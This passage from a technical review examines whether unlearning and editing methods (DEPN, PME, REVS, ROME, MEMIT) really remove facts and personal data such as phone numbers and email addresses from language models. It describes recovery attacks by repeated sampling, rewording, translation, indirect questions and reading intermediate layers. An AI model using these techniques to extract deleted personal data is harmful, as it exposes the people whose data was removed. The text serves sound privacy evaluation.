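An edit can carry over to almost every rewording and still fail against this attack. Suppose that each sampled answer has a 2% chance of containing the deleted fact and that the 20 samples are independent. The chance that at least one of them contains it is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$$

A test with one query per fact would show the edit working 98% of the time, but an attacker with 20 tries per fact would recover a third of the facts. On the same assumption, a leak in only 1.7% of samples would be enough to produce the 29% measured on GPT-J.

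Real samples are not independent. If a rewording gets past the edit, several of the five answers to it will probably contain the fact, because they all come from the same probability distribution. In the extreme case, each wording has a 2% chance of getting past the edit and all five answers to it agree. The attacker then has only four independent tries, one per wording, and succeeds about 8% of the time ($1 - 0.98^{4}$).

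Some deleted facts in GPT-J probably leak easily and others hardly at all. If every fact leaked independently in 2% of samples, doubling the number of samples from 20 to 40 would raise the success rate from 33% to 55%, but the measured rate barely rose after 20. Differences between facts could explain this. If one fact in ten leaks in 20% of samples and the others never leak, the average is still 2%, but no number of samples will recover more than 10% of the facts.

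An average over prompts is therefore a poor measure of whether a deletion worked. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) scores a model by its worst result over a set of paraphrases. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) counts a fact as forgotten only if none of the questions about it reveals the answer. Both scores still depend on how many questions the tester thinks to ask.

### Adding paraphrases to the edit

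The Input Rephrasing defense of Patil and colleagues deletes the answer for several wordings at once. It generates five paraphrases of the original prompt with the same model that the attacker uses, then applies Fact Erasure to all six prompts. The defense works if the attacker uses exactly those paraphrases, but fails if the attacker's paraphrases differ at all.

With ROME on CounterFact, the rewording attack recovered 29.3% of the answers under this defense and 22.8% under plain Fact Erasure. On zsRE, the figures were 29.1% and 15.6%. The defense also made the logit lens attacks more successful. Head Projection's success rate rose from 22.2% to 56.4% on CounterFact and from 41.4% to 84.8% on zsRE.

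Adding paraphrases made the edit less effective even against paraphrases, probably because one small edit had to cover six prompts and had less effect on each. The rewrite score for the original prompt dropped from 94.8% to 80.6% on zsRE, but only from 99.7% to 98.9% on CounterFact.

An experiment in the appendix fits this explanation. Constrained fine-tuning with Fact Erasure changed GPT-J much more than ROME did, and there the paraphrases lowered the attack's success from 29.1% to 13.1%. But with or without them, deleting one fact this way reduced the model's accuracy by about 4 points on random facts and 27 on neighboring ones. The main text reports similar damage from making the edits more aggressive: 4.7 points on random facts and 27.8 on neighboring ones, compared with 0.7 and 6.2 for the defense with ordinary ROME edits.

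Anyone who trains on paraphrases should at least test on different ones. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) does this, using three language models to write five test paraphrases of each question. Some of these still elicit the correct answer when the original question no longer does.

### Later tests with reworded questions

Most later studies test unlearned models, but Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, tested edited ones. They edited Llama-2-7B to refuse 40 factual questions and used GPT-4 to reword the questions. They measured the share of the true answer's words that appeared in the model's reply, which averaged 0.82 before any edit.

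| Method | Original questions | Reworded questions | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

ROME and MEMIT appear to resist rewording, but they broke the model, which could no longer answer questions about other facts either. Among the methods that left the model usable, AlphaEdit resisted rewording best. GRACE, which stores its edits in a separate lookup table, hid little under the original wording and almost nothing when the wording changed. Li and colleagues improved AlphaEdit and WISE somewhat by having the model write a refusal suited to each question instead of using a stock "I don't know". These scores are averages, though, so they don't show how many answers an attacker with 20 tries would get.

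*Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) found much less leakage. Across the unlearning methods it tested, rewording the questions changed the scores on deleted facts by between −3.7 and +1.6 percentage points and rarely recovered anything. This is good evidence that a reworded question isn't usually better for the attacker than the original. This is consistent with the GPT-J result, because two wordings with the same average score may leak different facts, and an attacker who tries both gets the facts that either one leaks.

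In *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025), an unlearned Llama-2-7B still gave reworded versions of the deleted answers a probability of up to 17.48%. The probability was often higher when the question was also reworded. This is a greater risk for a sentence about someone's illness than for a phone number, which can be written in few other ways.

Some of these recoveries will be guesses. Several of the studies use TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors. Researchers train one model on the full set and a comparison model on only the part to be kept. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that the comparison model often answers the deleted questions correctly, apparently because the invented authors resemble one another. A paraphrase test that counts every correct answer as a leak would therefore report leaks from a model that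 was never trained on the deleted data.

### Indirect questions and step-by-step reasoning

A question can also reverse the fact or leave its subject unnamed. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* uses the Challenger disaster as an example. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A reverse question gives the 73 seconds and asks which shuttle it was. An indirect question refers to "the disaster of January 1986", so the model has to work out the subject first. For personal data, a reverse question would give a phone number and ask whose it is.

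*Step-by-Step Reasoning Attack* (Sinha, Baser and colleagues, 2025) generates such questions automatically. A helper model with access to the deleted fact generates a step-by-step explanation of it, and each step becomes the basis for new questions. People filter the questions before the attacker puts them to the unlearned model. The researchers tested the attack on facts about Harry Potter and Spider-Man.

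Indirect questions did not consistently succeed more often than direct ones. Against Opt-Out, an unlearning method that mostly produces refusals, direct questions about Harry Potter succeeded 62.5% of the time on a Llama model and indirect ones 20%. Against another method, WHP, the rates were 27.5% for direct questions and 40% for indirect ones. UnStar, which trains the model on false alternatives, did best on a Mistral model, where direct questions succeeded 15% of the time and indirect ones never did.

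These rates may overstate how often the models leak. The study counts RMU, a method that disrupts the model's hidden states, as failing 100% of the time, although one of the RMU replies it prints is little more than a repeated list of animals. Some questions also contain the deleted name, and the scoring for direct and indirect questions looks for keywords in the reply, so a model that merely repeated the question could be counted as leaking. But some replies clearly leak the answer, such as one model's refusal to name Harry's school, which included the phrase "his Hogwarts house".

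*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) also found that questions requiring several steps of reasoning can recover deleted facts. This matters most for facts connected to many others, such as a person's employer or home town. A random phone number can't be worked out from other facts, so such a question works only if it leads the model to recall the number itself.

If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, anyone who can read that reasoning may also be able to recover deleted information from it. Yoon, Jeung and No found in *R-TOFU* that unlearning aimed only at the final answer leaves substantial traces of the deleted information in the reasoning.

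### Other languages and scripts

Translation changes nearly every token of a question while keeping its meaning. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, made Llama 3 unlearn TOFU facts in English, then compared its behavior on those facts with that of a model trained without them. The two models did not differ statistically in English, Spanish, Italian or romanized Hindi (Hindi written in Latin letters), but they did in Hindi's own script. When Llama 3 unlearned the facts in Hindi instead, the forgetting did not carry over consistently to the other languages.

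Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, extended such tests to 174 combinations of language and script. They measure what remains after unlearning as

$$\frac{p_{\text{unlearned}} - p_{\text{never trained}}}{p_{\text{trained}} - p_{\text{never trained}}}$$

where each $p$ is the average probability that a model gives to the correct answers. Zero means that the unlearned model does no better than one that never saw the data, which is the comparison that removal requires, and 1 means that unlearning achieved nothing.

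RMU removed almost all access to the facts in the language used for unlearning. But it removed at least 90% of access in only 18% of the other languages, and 75% remained in the worst one. GradDiff, which trains the model away from the deleted data while training it on the data to keep, left 26% in the worst language. Unlearning in every language at once did more damage to other knowledge.

Changing only a question's script can get around unlearning. After a model unlearned with questions in romanized Hindi, its probability of giving one correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. When Skow and colleagues asked the same question in Hindi's own script, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

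The language of the answer also matters. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that models answered questions in other languages much better when told to reply in the language in which they had learned the facts. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, forcing a model to answer in a different language from the question recovered less. The two results are compatible if a model can understand a question in one language but express the fact well only in another. An email address is the same in any language, so this obstacle should matter less for personal data.

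Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) tested real personal data in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*. They translated or paraphrased English web passages that lead up to an email address, phone number or Twitter handle, then had each model give its single most probable continuation. For three of the seven models, the table shows how many of 4,695 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers each completed correctly.

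| Model | Data | Original English | French translation | English paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Email | 726 | 121 | 226 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Email | 329 | 195 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Email | 328 | 210 | 123 |
| GPT-J 6B | Phone | 495 | 18 | 50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Phone | 388 | 111 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Phone | 285 | 54 | 31 |

For the two multilingual models, a faithful French translation worked better than a loose English paraphrase. However, the study has no comparison model, and a translated passage keeps any name, domain or similar number that could help a model guess the answer. Luo and colleagues raised this same problem.

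When prompts were paraphrased, GPT-J produced about 70% fewer correct email addresses and 90% fewer correct phone numbers. A reworded prompt can recover private data from an edited model only if it gets past the edit and still triggers the memory, and triggering the memory seems much harder for a phone number than for a university's country. The 29% from CounterFact is therefore probably too high for phone numbers, although an attacker with 20 samples would do better than one with a single try.

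The study found that the hidden states for a passage and its translation are most similar in the middle layers. Nazare and colleagues suggest that an edit might remove the link between the English wording and the data but leave this shared representation intact, and they propose repeating their measurements on edited models to find out. The study used seven unedited models, so it doesn't show that translation defeats an edit.

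## Editing phone numbers, names and email addresses out of a model

Two studies edited real personal data out of a model and then tried to recover it, whereas Nazare and colleagues attacked unedited models and Patil and colleagues deleted public facts. In the DEPN study, Wu and colleagues suppressed phone numbers in BERT-base without removing them. In *Private Memorization Editing*, Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025) rewrote the feed-forward matrices of GPT-Neo and GPT-J. Afterwards, an attack that had recovered 537 email addresses from GPT-J recovered none. But the two studies measured success so differently that the second edit may have removed no more than the first.

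### How DEPN chooses neurons

DEPN works on a sentence with the private part left blank, such as "__ is a senior writer at ESPN.com", where the blank stands for a person's name. BERT fills in blanks instead of predicting the next token, so it gives a probability to each token of the name. If $Y = y_1, \dots, y_n$ is the private sequence and $X$ is the rest of the sentence, the probability of a leak is

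$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid X)$$

Earlier methods for locating facts could score only one token at a time. DEPN multiplies the probabilities of the tokens, so it can score a whole name or phone number.

The next step is to score every neuron in the feed-forward layers. Suppose that a neuron's normal activation for this sentence is $\beta$. DEPN raises the activation from near zero to $\beta$ in $m = 20$ equal steps, and at each step measures how quickly the log-probability of the private sequence changes. Averaging these rates and multiplying by $\beta$ gives the neuron's score:

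$$\text{Att}(w) = \frac{\beta}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial \ln P(y_i \mid X,\, w = \tfrac{j}{m}\beta)}{\partial w}$$

This technique is called integrated gradients. With small enough steps, the score equals the log-probability with the neuron at its normal activation minus the log-probability with the neuron off. A neuron that doubles the probability of a phone number therefore scores about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Measuring the rate only at full activation could miss important neurons, because a probability already close to 1 barely responds to small changes in activation.

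When there are several private sequences to delete, DEPN selects neurons for each sequence based on that sequence's scores, then sets the activations of the most frequently selected neurons to zero. This favors neurons that many of the sequences share, so a phone number that depends mostly on its own neurons will have little influence on which neurons are zeroed.

### What the drop in exposure means

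Wu and colleagues selected 20 phone numbers that the model had memorized, 20 names and 100 random sentences. For the phone numbers they measured exposure. If $c$ is the true number, $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of possible numbers, and the model ranks them from most to least probable,

$$\text{exposure}(c) = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}| - \log_2 \text{rank}(c)$$

Exposure rises by one point, or bit, each time the rank halves. A number halfway down the list has an exposure of 1, and ranking the numbers at random would give an average of about 1.44.

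The table compares four versions of BERT. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model spreads its probability over, so a low value means good predictions. The goal for the private sentences is a high perplexity.

| Model | Phone numbers (exposure) | Names (rank score) | Private sentences (perplexity) | Other Enron text (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on Enron | 1.58 | 0.87 | 10.05 | 25.23 |
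| Trained on Enron | 15.74 | 1.21 | 2.30 | 3.07 |
| Trained, then edited with DEPN | 9.78 | 1.15 | 3.67 | 3.11 |
| Trained with differential privacy | 3.12 | 0.95 | 8.82 | 5.43 |

The edit lowered the exposure of the phone numbers by 5.96 bits, so the true number typically ranks about 60 times lower than before ($2^{5.96} \approx 62$). Exposure is still 8.20 bits higher than in the model that never saw the emails, a factor of nearly 300. The edit closed 42% of the gap in bits between the original model and that one.

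Wu and colleagues don't give the size of $\mathcal{R}$. If the attacker knows the area code and has ten million numbers to choose from, the true number would typically rank around 180th before the edit, 11,000th after it, and 3.3 millionth in the model without the emails. An attacker with twenty guesses would usually fail in all three cases, so exposure can detect memorization that a count of successful extractions would miss.

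These averages combine phone numbers with very different results. In a separate breakdown, the average for phone numbers that occurred at least ten times in the training data fell from 23.15 to 15.59, while the average for rarer ones fell from 8.90 to 6.89. After the edit, the frequent numbers were still on average above 15, the threshold that Wu and colleagues use to classify a phone number as memorized.

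The gap is also wider because the reference model has learned nothing else about Enron. Phone numbers at one company often share their first digits, and a model that had learned three of these digits and nothing else about the number would gain about 10 bits. The remaining 8 bits could therefore come largely from shared digits. But shared digits don't easily explain why frequent numbers remain so much more exposed than rare ones, so the edited model probably still holds some individual numbers.

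Wu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Privacy Seesaw in Large Language Models*, tested DEPN on GPT-2 against a better reference, a model retrained on the Enron emails with the private data removed. Retraining took 68 hours. The retrained model predicted other Enron text about as well as the original, with a perplexity of 9.03 compared with 8.83. The average exposure of 93 memorized phone numbers was 16.13 in the original model and 3.44 in the retrained one. DEPN reduced it to 11.85 when it located neurons using only the 22 most exposed numbers, and to 10.92 when it used all 93. Even the better result is 7.5 bits above the retrained model, or a factor of about 180. However, the retraining data lacked the other phone numbers too, so the retrained model had little chance to learn common prefixes.

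### Names, differential privacy and other prompts

DEPN was less effective on names. The researchers scored them by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1/rank over the tokens of a name. The edit lowered the score from 1.21 to 1.15, less than a fifth of the way to the 0.87 of the model that never saw the emails. An average of 1/rank can't exceed 1, so the scale of these scores is unclear and the comparison is only a rough guide.

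Differential privacy protected all three kinds of data better than DEPN did. During training, it limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise. It lowered the exposure of the phone numbers to 3.12, but the model predicted other Enron text noticeably worse and took 1.8 times as long to train as one without this protection. Editing out the phone numbers with DEPN took about 2% of the unprotected model's training time. A developer who discovers a leak after training can use DEPN, but would have to retrain the model to use differential privacy. The advantage of differential privacy was also much smaller on GPT-2, where it had an exposure of 10.45 and a worse perplexity than DEPN.

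Wu and colleagues also switched off an equal number of neurons at random. This lowered the exposure of the phone numbers from 15.54 to 12.48, while switching off the neurons DEPN had chosen lowered it to 9.78. More than half of DEPN's improvement therefore didn't depend on which neurons were switched off. Selecting them with DEPN lowered exposure by a further 2.7 bits, a factor of about 6.5.

The tests with other prompts are weaker evidence of robustness than the researchers suggest. In the training text, all the phone numbers tested followed the words "Contact me at". With that prompt, the edit lowered exposure from 12.52 to 9.77, and two versions that differed only in a word or a colon showed drops of 1.8 and 2.8 bits. "Call me at", "My phone number is" and "You can call me at" showed drops of only 0.2 to 0.5 bits. With "My phone number is", exposure after the edit was still 12.96, higher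 than with "Contact me at" before the edit. Paraphrased questions exposed the same weakness in edits of public facts.

DEPN also works less well on large batches. For 1,000 phone numbers, the researchers switched off 2,000 neurons, but the average exposure fell only from 8.32 to 8.03. Perplexity on other Enron text rose from 3.07 to 3.81, so the model lost more of its general ability than it did with 20 numbers.

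Deleting one person's data at their request can make another person's data easier to extract. In the GPT-2 experiment that used all 93 memorized numbers, exposure increased for 842 of the 27,357 other phone numbers in the emails. Wu, Dong and colleagues call this the privacy seesaw. The count includes increases of any size, and exposure fell for most of the other numbers, so the average risk went down. But a lower average doesn't protect the people whose numbers became easier to extract.

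### Private Memorization Editing

Ruzzetti and colleagues based Private Memorization Editing (PME) on the observation that models reproduce personal data more often when continuing a familiar text than when given a person's name. An earlier method by some of the same researchers, described in *Enhancing Data Privacy in Large Language Models through Private Association Editing* (2024), was designed to break the link between the name and the data. PME instead changes how the model continues the training text.

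The researchers first attack the model by giving it the 200 tokens that precede each email address or phone number in the training text, and keep the cases where it completes the item correctly. They then choose a harmless replacement, such as "mail@domain.com", and search for a final hidden state $x^{*}$ that makes the replacement likely.

PME then divides the work of producing $x^{*}$ among the layers. Let $s^{l}$ be the sum of the feed-forward outputs up to layer $l$, taken at the last token of the prompt, and let $x^{L}$ be the original final hidden state. The share of layer $l$ is

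$$w^{l} = \frac{s^{l} \cdot x^{L}}{\sum_{i=1}^{L-1} s^{i} \cdot x^{L}}$$

The share is large if the running total at that layer already points strongly in the direction of the final state. The target value for the layer is $v^{*} = w^{l}x^{*}$, and the key is the vector of activations at the end of the 200-token prompt. With the keys and target values of all the leaked items in the matrices $K^{*}$ and $V^{*}$, PME changes the layer's matrix by

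$$\Delta^{l} = (V^{*} - V_0^{*})\,K^{*T}\big(K_0K_0^{T} + K^{*}K^{*T}\big)^{-1}$$

Here $V_0^{*}$ holds the layer's current responses to those keys, and $K_0$ holds keys from random Wikipedia text, which keep the layer's other responses roughly the same. This is MEMIT's least-squares solution. However, MEMIT takes its key from the person's name and edits only a few layers, while PME edits layers throughout the network.

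### Attacks with training text and with names

The researchers tested PME on 3,333 email addresses from the Enron emails and 4,503 phone numbers from web pages, all of them in the Pile. They used two kinds of attack that Huang and colleagues had distinguished. Memorization attacks prompted the model with the 50, 100 or 200 tokens before the item in the training text, and association attacks used a new sentence or header with the person's name. An attack succeeded if the correct item appeared in the model's next 100 tokens. The table shows how many items the memorization attacks recovered before and after the edit.

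| Model | Data | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Email | 96 → 0 | 148 → 0 | 179 → 0 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Phone | 16 → 0 | 27 → 1 | 34 → 1 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Email | 176 → 0 | 246 → 0 | 286 → 1 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Phone | 35 → 0 | 60 → 0 | 74 → 2 |
| GPT-J 6B | Email | 353 → 1 | 476 → 1 | 537 → 0 |
| GPT-J 6B | Phone | 99 → 1 | 125 → 3 | 161 → 5 |

Web addresses were harder to delete from the smallest model, where the longest prompts still recovered 16 of 75 after the edit. In the association attacks, the four prompts recovered 5, 2, 26 and 68 email addresses from the original GPT-J, and none after the edit. They recovered no phone numbers from any of the three models even before the edit, so they don't test how well PME protects phone numbers.

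The edit used only the 200-token prompts, so the shorter prompts test whether its protection extends to other prompts. GRACE reduced the number of email addresses leaked by GPT-J from 537 to 7 when the attacker used the same prompts as the edit. With 50-token prompts, 313 of the original 353 still leaked. PME and MEMIT both passed this test. After editing with MEMIT, GPT-J leaked at most one email address and two phone numbers at any of the three prompt lengths.

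PME's advantage over MEMIT is clearer for web addresses and for the effect on other text. When Ruzzetti and colleagues edited all the leaked items out of GPT-J at once, the 200-token attack recovered 2 of the 866 after PME and 4 after MEMIT. Continuations of unrelated passages also stayed closer to the original model's after PME. On text from books, the similarity score was 0.90 for PME and 0.81 for MEMIT, where 1 means identical.

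The researchers also looked for an effect like the privacy seesaw. After this larger edit, PME's GPT-J produced between 54 and 74 items of apparent personal data that it hadn't produced before, depending on the prompt length, and none was correct. This is reassuring, but the test would miss a number that had risen from 10,000th to 10th in the model's ranking.

The main results have the same limitation, because the attacks take the most probable token at each step and so make only one guess per prompt. If the true phone number ranks first before an edit and 60th afterwards, it counts as deleted, although an attacker with a hundred guesses would find it. DEPN's edit typically lowered a number's rank by a factor of about 60. Nobody has measured exposure after PME, so we don't know whether it pushed the numbers much further down the list or only a little way.

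Ruzzetti and colleagues justify using a single guess by showing that beam search, which keeps several partial continuations and picks the best, recovered about as many addresses from GPT-J. But they ran that comparison before the edit, when a memorized address was the most probable continuation. After the edit, the replacement should usually be the most probable, and the true address may come second. An attacker who recognized "mail@domain.com" as a replacement could block it and see what the model produces instead.

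Neither the original DEPN study nor the PME study tested attacks that read the intermediate layers, sample many answers to the same prompt, retrain the edited model or compare its weights with the original ones. The lack of a test on intermediate layers matters particularly for PME, because its objective resembles that of Empty Response, which left many public facts readable in GPT-J's middle layers. PME might do better because it changes many more layers.

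### Is the data only in the neurons that the method finds?

Switching off privacy neurons can remove a phone number only if those neurons hold everything the model has learned about it. On GPT-2, DEPN switched off more than 2,500 neurons and reduced exposure to 8.18, still well above the retrained model's 3.44. Perplexity nearly doubled, from 8.83 to 16.74. Either the method missed some of the neurons that stored the data, or other parts of the model stored it too.

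In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) made models memorize a new sentence by training only a small random set of feed-forward columns, then checked whether integrated gradients and four other methods could find those columns. All five did much better than chance, but two methods that learn to switch off many neurons together beat integrated gradients in almost every comparison. Integrated gradients scores each neuron separately, so it can miss neurons that matter only in combination.

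In a second experiment, the researchers switched off neurons to erase passages that the models had memorized during ordinary training. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons with the highest integrated-gradients scores lowered the share of correctly predicted tokens in the target passage by 30 to 41 percentage points. The most effective methods lowered it by about 58 points, but on Pythia-6.9B, an open model, the method that did so also lowered accuracy on other memorized passages by 15 points. Erasing one mailing address sometimes damaged the model's memory of others. Chang and colleagues note that the method may have identified the wrong neurons, or the model may use the same neurons for several addresses. If it does, no choice of neurons will delete one person's address without affecting other people's.

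Different methods also find privacy neurons in different places. DEPN found most of them in the top three layers of BERT. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, trained an on-off switch for every neuron to suppress personal data while keeping ordinary predictions intact and switching off as few neurons as possible. They found privacy neurons spread almost evenly across the layers of GPT-Neo. Both findings could be right, since the models differ, but the location may also depend on the search method.

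This method hid more of the private data than integrated gradients did in Chang and colleagues' experiments, though the models and data were different. On the Enron data, it reduced the share of private tokens predicted correctly from 46% to 6% in the smallest GPT-Neo model, and from 52% to 18% in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. On a second dataset, of court judgments, it had to switch off about 3.5% of the neurons to bring accuracy on personal data close to zero, but ordinary predictions had already started to get worse at 2%.

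Other studies disagree about how concentrated memorized text is in a model. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites a study in which fine-tuning a small subset of weights was enough to erase memorized paragraphs. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarizes work suggesting that memorization is more spread out, with many different tokens in a passage triggering recall and the model filling the gaps with its general knowledge of language. These findings can be partly reconciled, because changing a few weights can stop the model from outputting a passage even if much of the information remains stored elsewhere in the model.

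*Memorization Sinks* (2025) tried to separate memorized text from general ability during training. Repeated sequences could change only one group of neurons in each layer, and all other text could change only the rest. Removing the first group should have removed the memorized text without other harm, but it made the model worse at predicting other text, and the damage grew as training went on. If memory and general ability depend on each other even in a model built to separate them, it seems unlikely that memorized text can be removed from an ordinary model without harming its general ability.

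### Later methods that edit neurons

The 2024 study of GPT-2 replaced zeroing with a gentler change, shifting the neurons' activations while the model was running. The shift was based on the average difference between activations on private sentences and on copies that contained harmless numbers. With more than 2,500 neurons shifted, perplexity rose only to 10.20 and exposure fell to 2.71, slightly below the retrained model's, so by exposure alone the edit did as well as retraining. But the shift leaves the columns of $W$ unchanged, so anyone with the weights could recover the original model by running it without the shift.

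Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons*, tested DEPN with questions in languages other than English. They trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on English texts that included the jobs, phone numbers and email addresses of invented people. DEPN lowered the mean reciprocal rank of the private tokens by 23.2% for questions in English, but by only 10.0% to 13.8% in French, Spanish, German, Japanese and Chinese. These results support Nazare and colleagues' suggestion that an edit made in one language can leave the data accessible from others.

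The researchers then switched off two groups of neurons, those that contributed to leaks in all six languages and those specific to each language. This lowered the score by 23% to 32% on average, but much of the private data remained easy to find. Llama-3.1-8B's score, for example, fell from 0.60 to 0.46. For comparison, a model that always ranked the right token second would score 0.50. Some of the remaining score may come from guesswork, since some details can be guessed from a name. One of the invented people, Hiroko Sasaki, has the address hiroko_sasaki@outlook.org.

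More recent methods change both what they edit and how they find it. *PATCH*, by Hughes, Duddu and colleagues, finds and edits circuits, groups of connected components that together produce the leak, instead of single neurons. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) rewrites a neuron's column of $W$ without changing its activation, as Ashuach and colleagues do with REVS, their rank-based alternative to zeroing. Its adaptive version edits at one position in the memorized text, then scores the remaining positions again on the edited model before choosing the next. This version allowed less recovery than REVS while changing far fewer columns, although the balance between hiding the text and preserving other behavior varied between models.

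## Email addresses, web addresses and social security numbers under white-box attack

Ashuach and colleagues, unlike the researchers in the DEPN and PME studies, read their models' intermediate layers after editing out personal data. In the REVS study, they deleted email addresses, web addresses (URLs) and social security numbers, then ran three white-box attacks on the edited models. REVS protected the social security numbers almost completely and the email addresses less well. However, two of the three attacks are weak tests on Llama-3-8B, the study's main model.

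### The edit and the data

An attacker needs every token of an email address to extract it, so REVS lowers the ranks of only the two rarest. For each of these tokens, it finds layers where the token ranks high in the hidden state, then picks neurons in those layers that are strongly active on the prompt and whose columns favor the token. It multiplies a neuron's column by the output matrix $U$ to get one score per vocabulary token, and lowers the target token's score until the token falls to a chosen rank. It then converts the scores back into a column with the pseudo-inverse of $U$ (the nearest equivalent of an inverse for a matrix that isn't square). It edits neurons one at a time until the token ranks low enough.

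Llama-3-8B learned the email addresses and URLs in pretraining, and GPT-J has a separate set of email addresses. An item counted as memorized if the model completed it exactly, so the sets can also include addresses that the model could have guessed.

The researchers couldn't collect real social security numbers in the same way, so they wrote 200 synthetic sentences containing invented ones and fine-tuned the models to memorize them. The model before fine-tuning had never seen these numbers, so it could serve as the comparison model that the definition of removal requires, though the study doesn't take full advantage of this. No such model exists for the email addresses or URLs.

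### A score based on ranks

Patil and colleagues counted an attack as a success or a failure. Ashuach and colleagues use a graded score instead. If a target token has rank $r$ at some layer, counting the top token as 0, its score is

$$\text{score}(r) = \min\left(\frac{r}{k},\, 1\right), \qquad k = 100$$

A token outside the top 100 gets the full score of 1. At each layer, the sequence gets the highest score among its target tokens, because one well-hidden token is enough to spoil the address. The resistance score is then the lowest value at any layer, since the attacker can choose where to look:

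$$\text{resistance} = \min_{\ell}\; \max_{t}\; \min\left(\frac{r_t^{\ell}}{100},\, 1\right)$$

Here $r_t^{\ell}$ is the rank of token $t$ at layer $\ell$. The study averages this over all the sequences and multiplies by 100.

Suppose that Ilse Varenkamp, an invented person, has the address ilse.varenkamp@northmere.org, and that REVS has demoted the tokens "kamp" and "mere". An attacker reads two layers and finds these ranks:

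| Token | Layer 20 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|
| kamp | 30 | 250 |
| mere | 60 | 80 |

At layer 20 the tokens score 0.30 and 0.60, so the layer scores 0.60. At layer 30 they score 1 and 0.80, so the layer scores 1. The lower of the two layer scores is 0.60, so the address has a resistance of 60.

With a score of 60, both tokens are among the top 61 at layer 20, but the attacker still has about 3,700 pairs to try to find the address. To succeed within the earlier study's budget of 20 guesses for the whole answer, the attacker would need both tokens to rank in roughly the top four. The score therefore reflects partial exposure that a count of successful attacks would miss.

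The score is too generous to the edit in another respect. Suppose the example instead had "kamp" ranking 5 at layer 20 and 400 at layer 30, and "mere" ranking 300 at layer 20 and 10 at layer 30. Each layer hides one token, so both layers score 1 and the address gets a perfect 100. But an attacker doesn't have to read the whole address from one layer, and can find both tokens among the top 11 by taking "kamp" from layer 20 and "mere" from layer 30.

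The difference comes from the order of the two steps. Taking the best layer for each token first, and then the better-hidden token, would give 0.10 here. That order can never give a higher result than the published one:

$$\max_{t}\,\min_{\ell}\,\text{score}(r_t^{\ell}) \;\le\; \min_{\ell}\,\max_{t}\,\text{score}(r_t^{\ell})$$

How much this matters in practice depends on how often the two tokens appear at different layers. It would matter more for a method like REVS, which edits each token separately and selects layers for each.

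### Three attacks, and what makes them stricter

The logit-lens attack collects the 100 highest-ranked and 100 lowest-ranked tokens at every layer. It includes the lowest because an edit that pushes a token to the bottom of the ranking makes that token conspicuous. REVS avoids this by aiming to lower the token only to a chosen rank.

The delta attack collects the 100 tokens whose scores change most from one layer to the next. The perturbation attack inserts random characters into the original prompt and then applies the logit-lens attack. It is a cruder version of the rewording attack in which the attacker reads the hidden states instead of sampling answers.

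These attacks are stricter than the original ones in Patil and colleagues, which read a few chosen layers and kept 20 candidates in total. The logit-lens attack on Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, can collect up to 6,400 candidates for each token, so an edit that survives it has passed a demanding test for that token. But the results aren't directly comparable, because the new attacks have to expose two tokens at once, while the original ones needed only a single-token answer.

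### GPT-J, where the middle layers leak more

Ashuach and colleagues' project page has an earlier set of GPT-J results comparing REVS with constrained fine-tuning and a version of MEMIT adapted for deletion. In the table, "output only" is the same rank score taken from the final output, and "others kept" is specificity, the percentage of memorized items meant to stay that the model still produces. Higher is better throughout.

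| Data | Method | Output only | Logit lens | Delta | Perturbed | Others kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers | No edit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.1 | 26.5 | 100.0 |
| | Fine-tuning | 55.8 | 55.6 | 97.0 | 58.6 | 61.7 |
| | MEMIT | 98.5 | 97.5 | 97.9 | 90.9 | 84.2 |
| | REVS | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 70.3 |
| Email addresses | No edit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.8 | 44.2 | 100.0 |
| | Fine-tuning | 55.6 | 28.5 | 85.8 | 78.1 | 1.7 |
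| | MEMIT | 88.2 | 79.6 | 86.2 | 77.1 | 58.1 |
| | REVS | 97.2 | 81.1 | 87.1 | 82.6 | 69.0 |

REVS scores 97 on email addresses if the tester looks only at the output and 81 if the tester reads every layer with the logit lens. Under the second test, its lead over MEMIT shrinks from 9 points to 1.5, which is within the variation between repeated runs. REVS still keeps more of the other addresses and is more resistant to perturbed prompts, but the middle layers contain nearly as much about the targeted addresses after a REVS edit as after a MEMIT edit.

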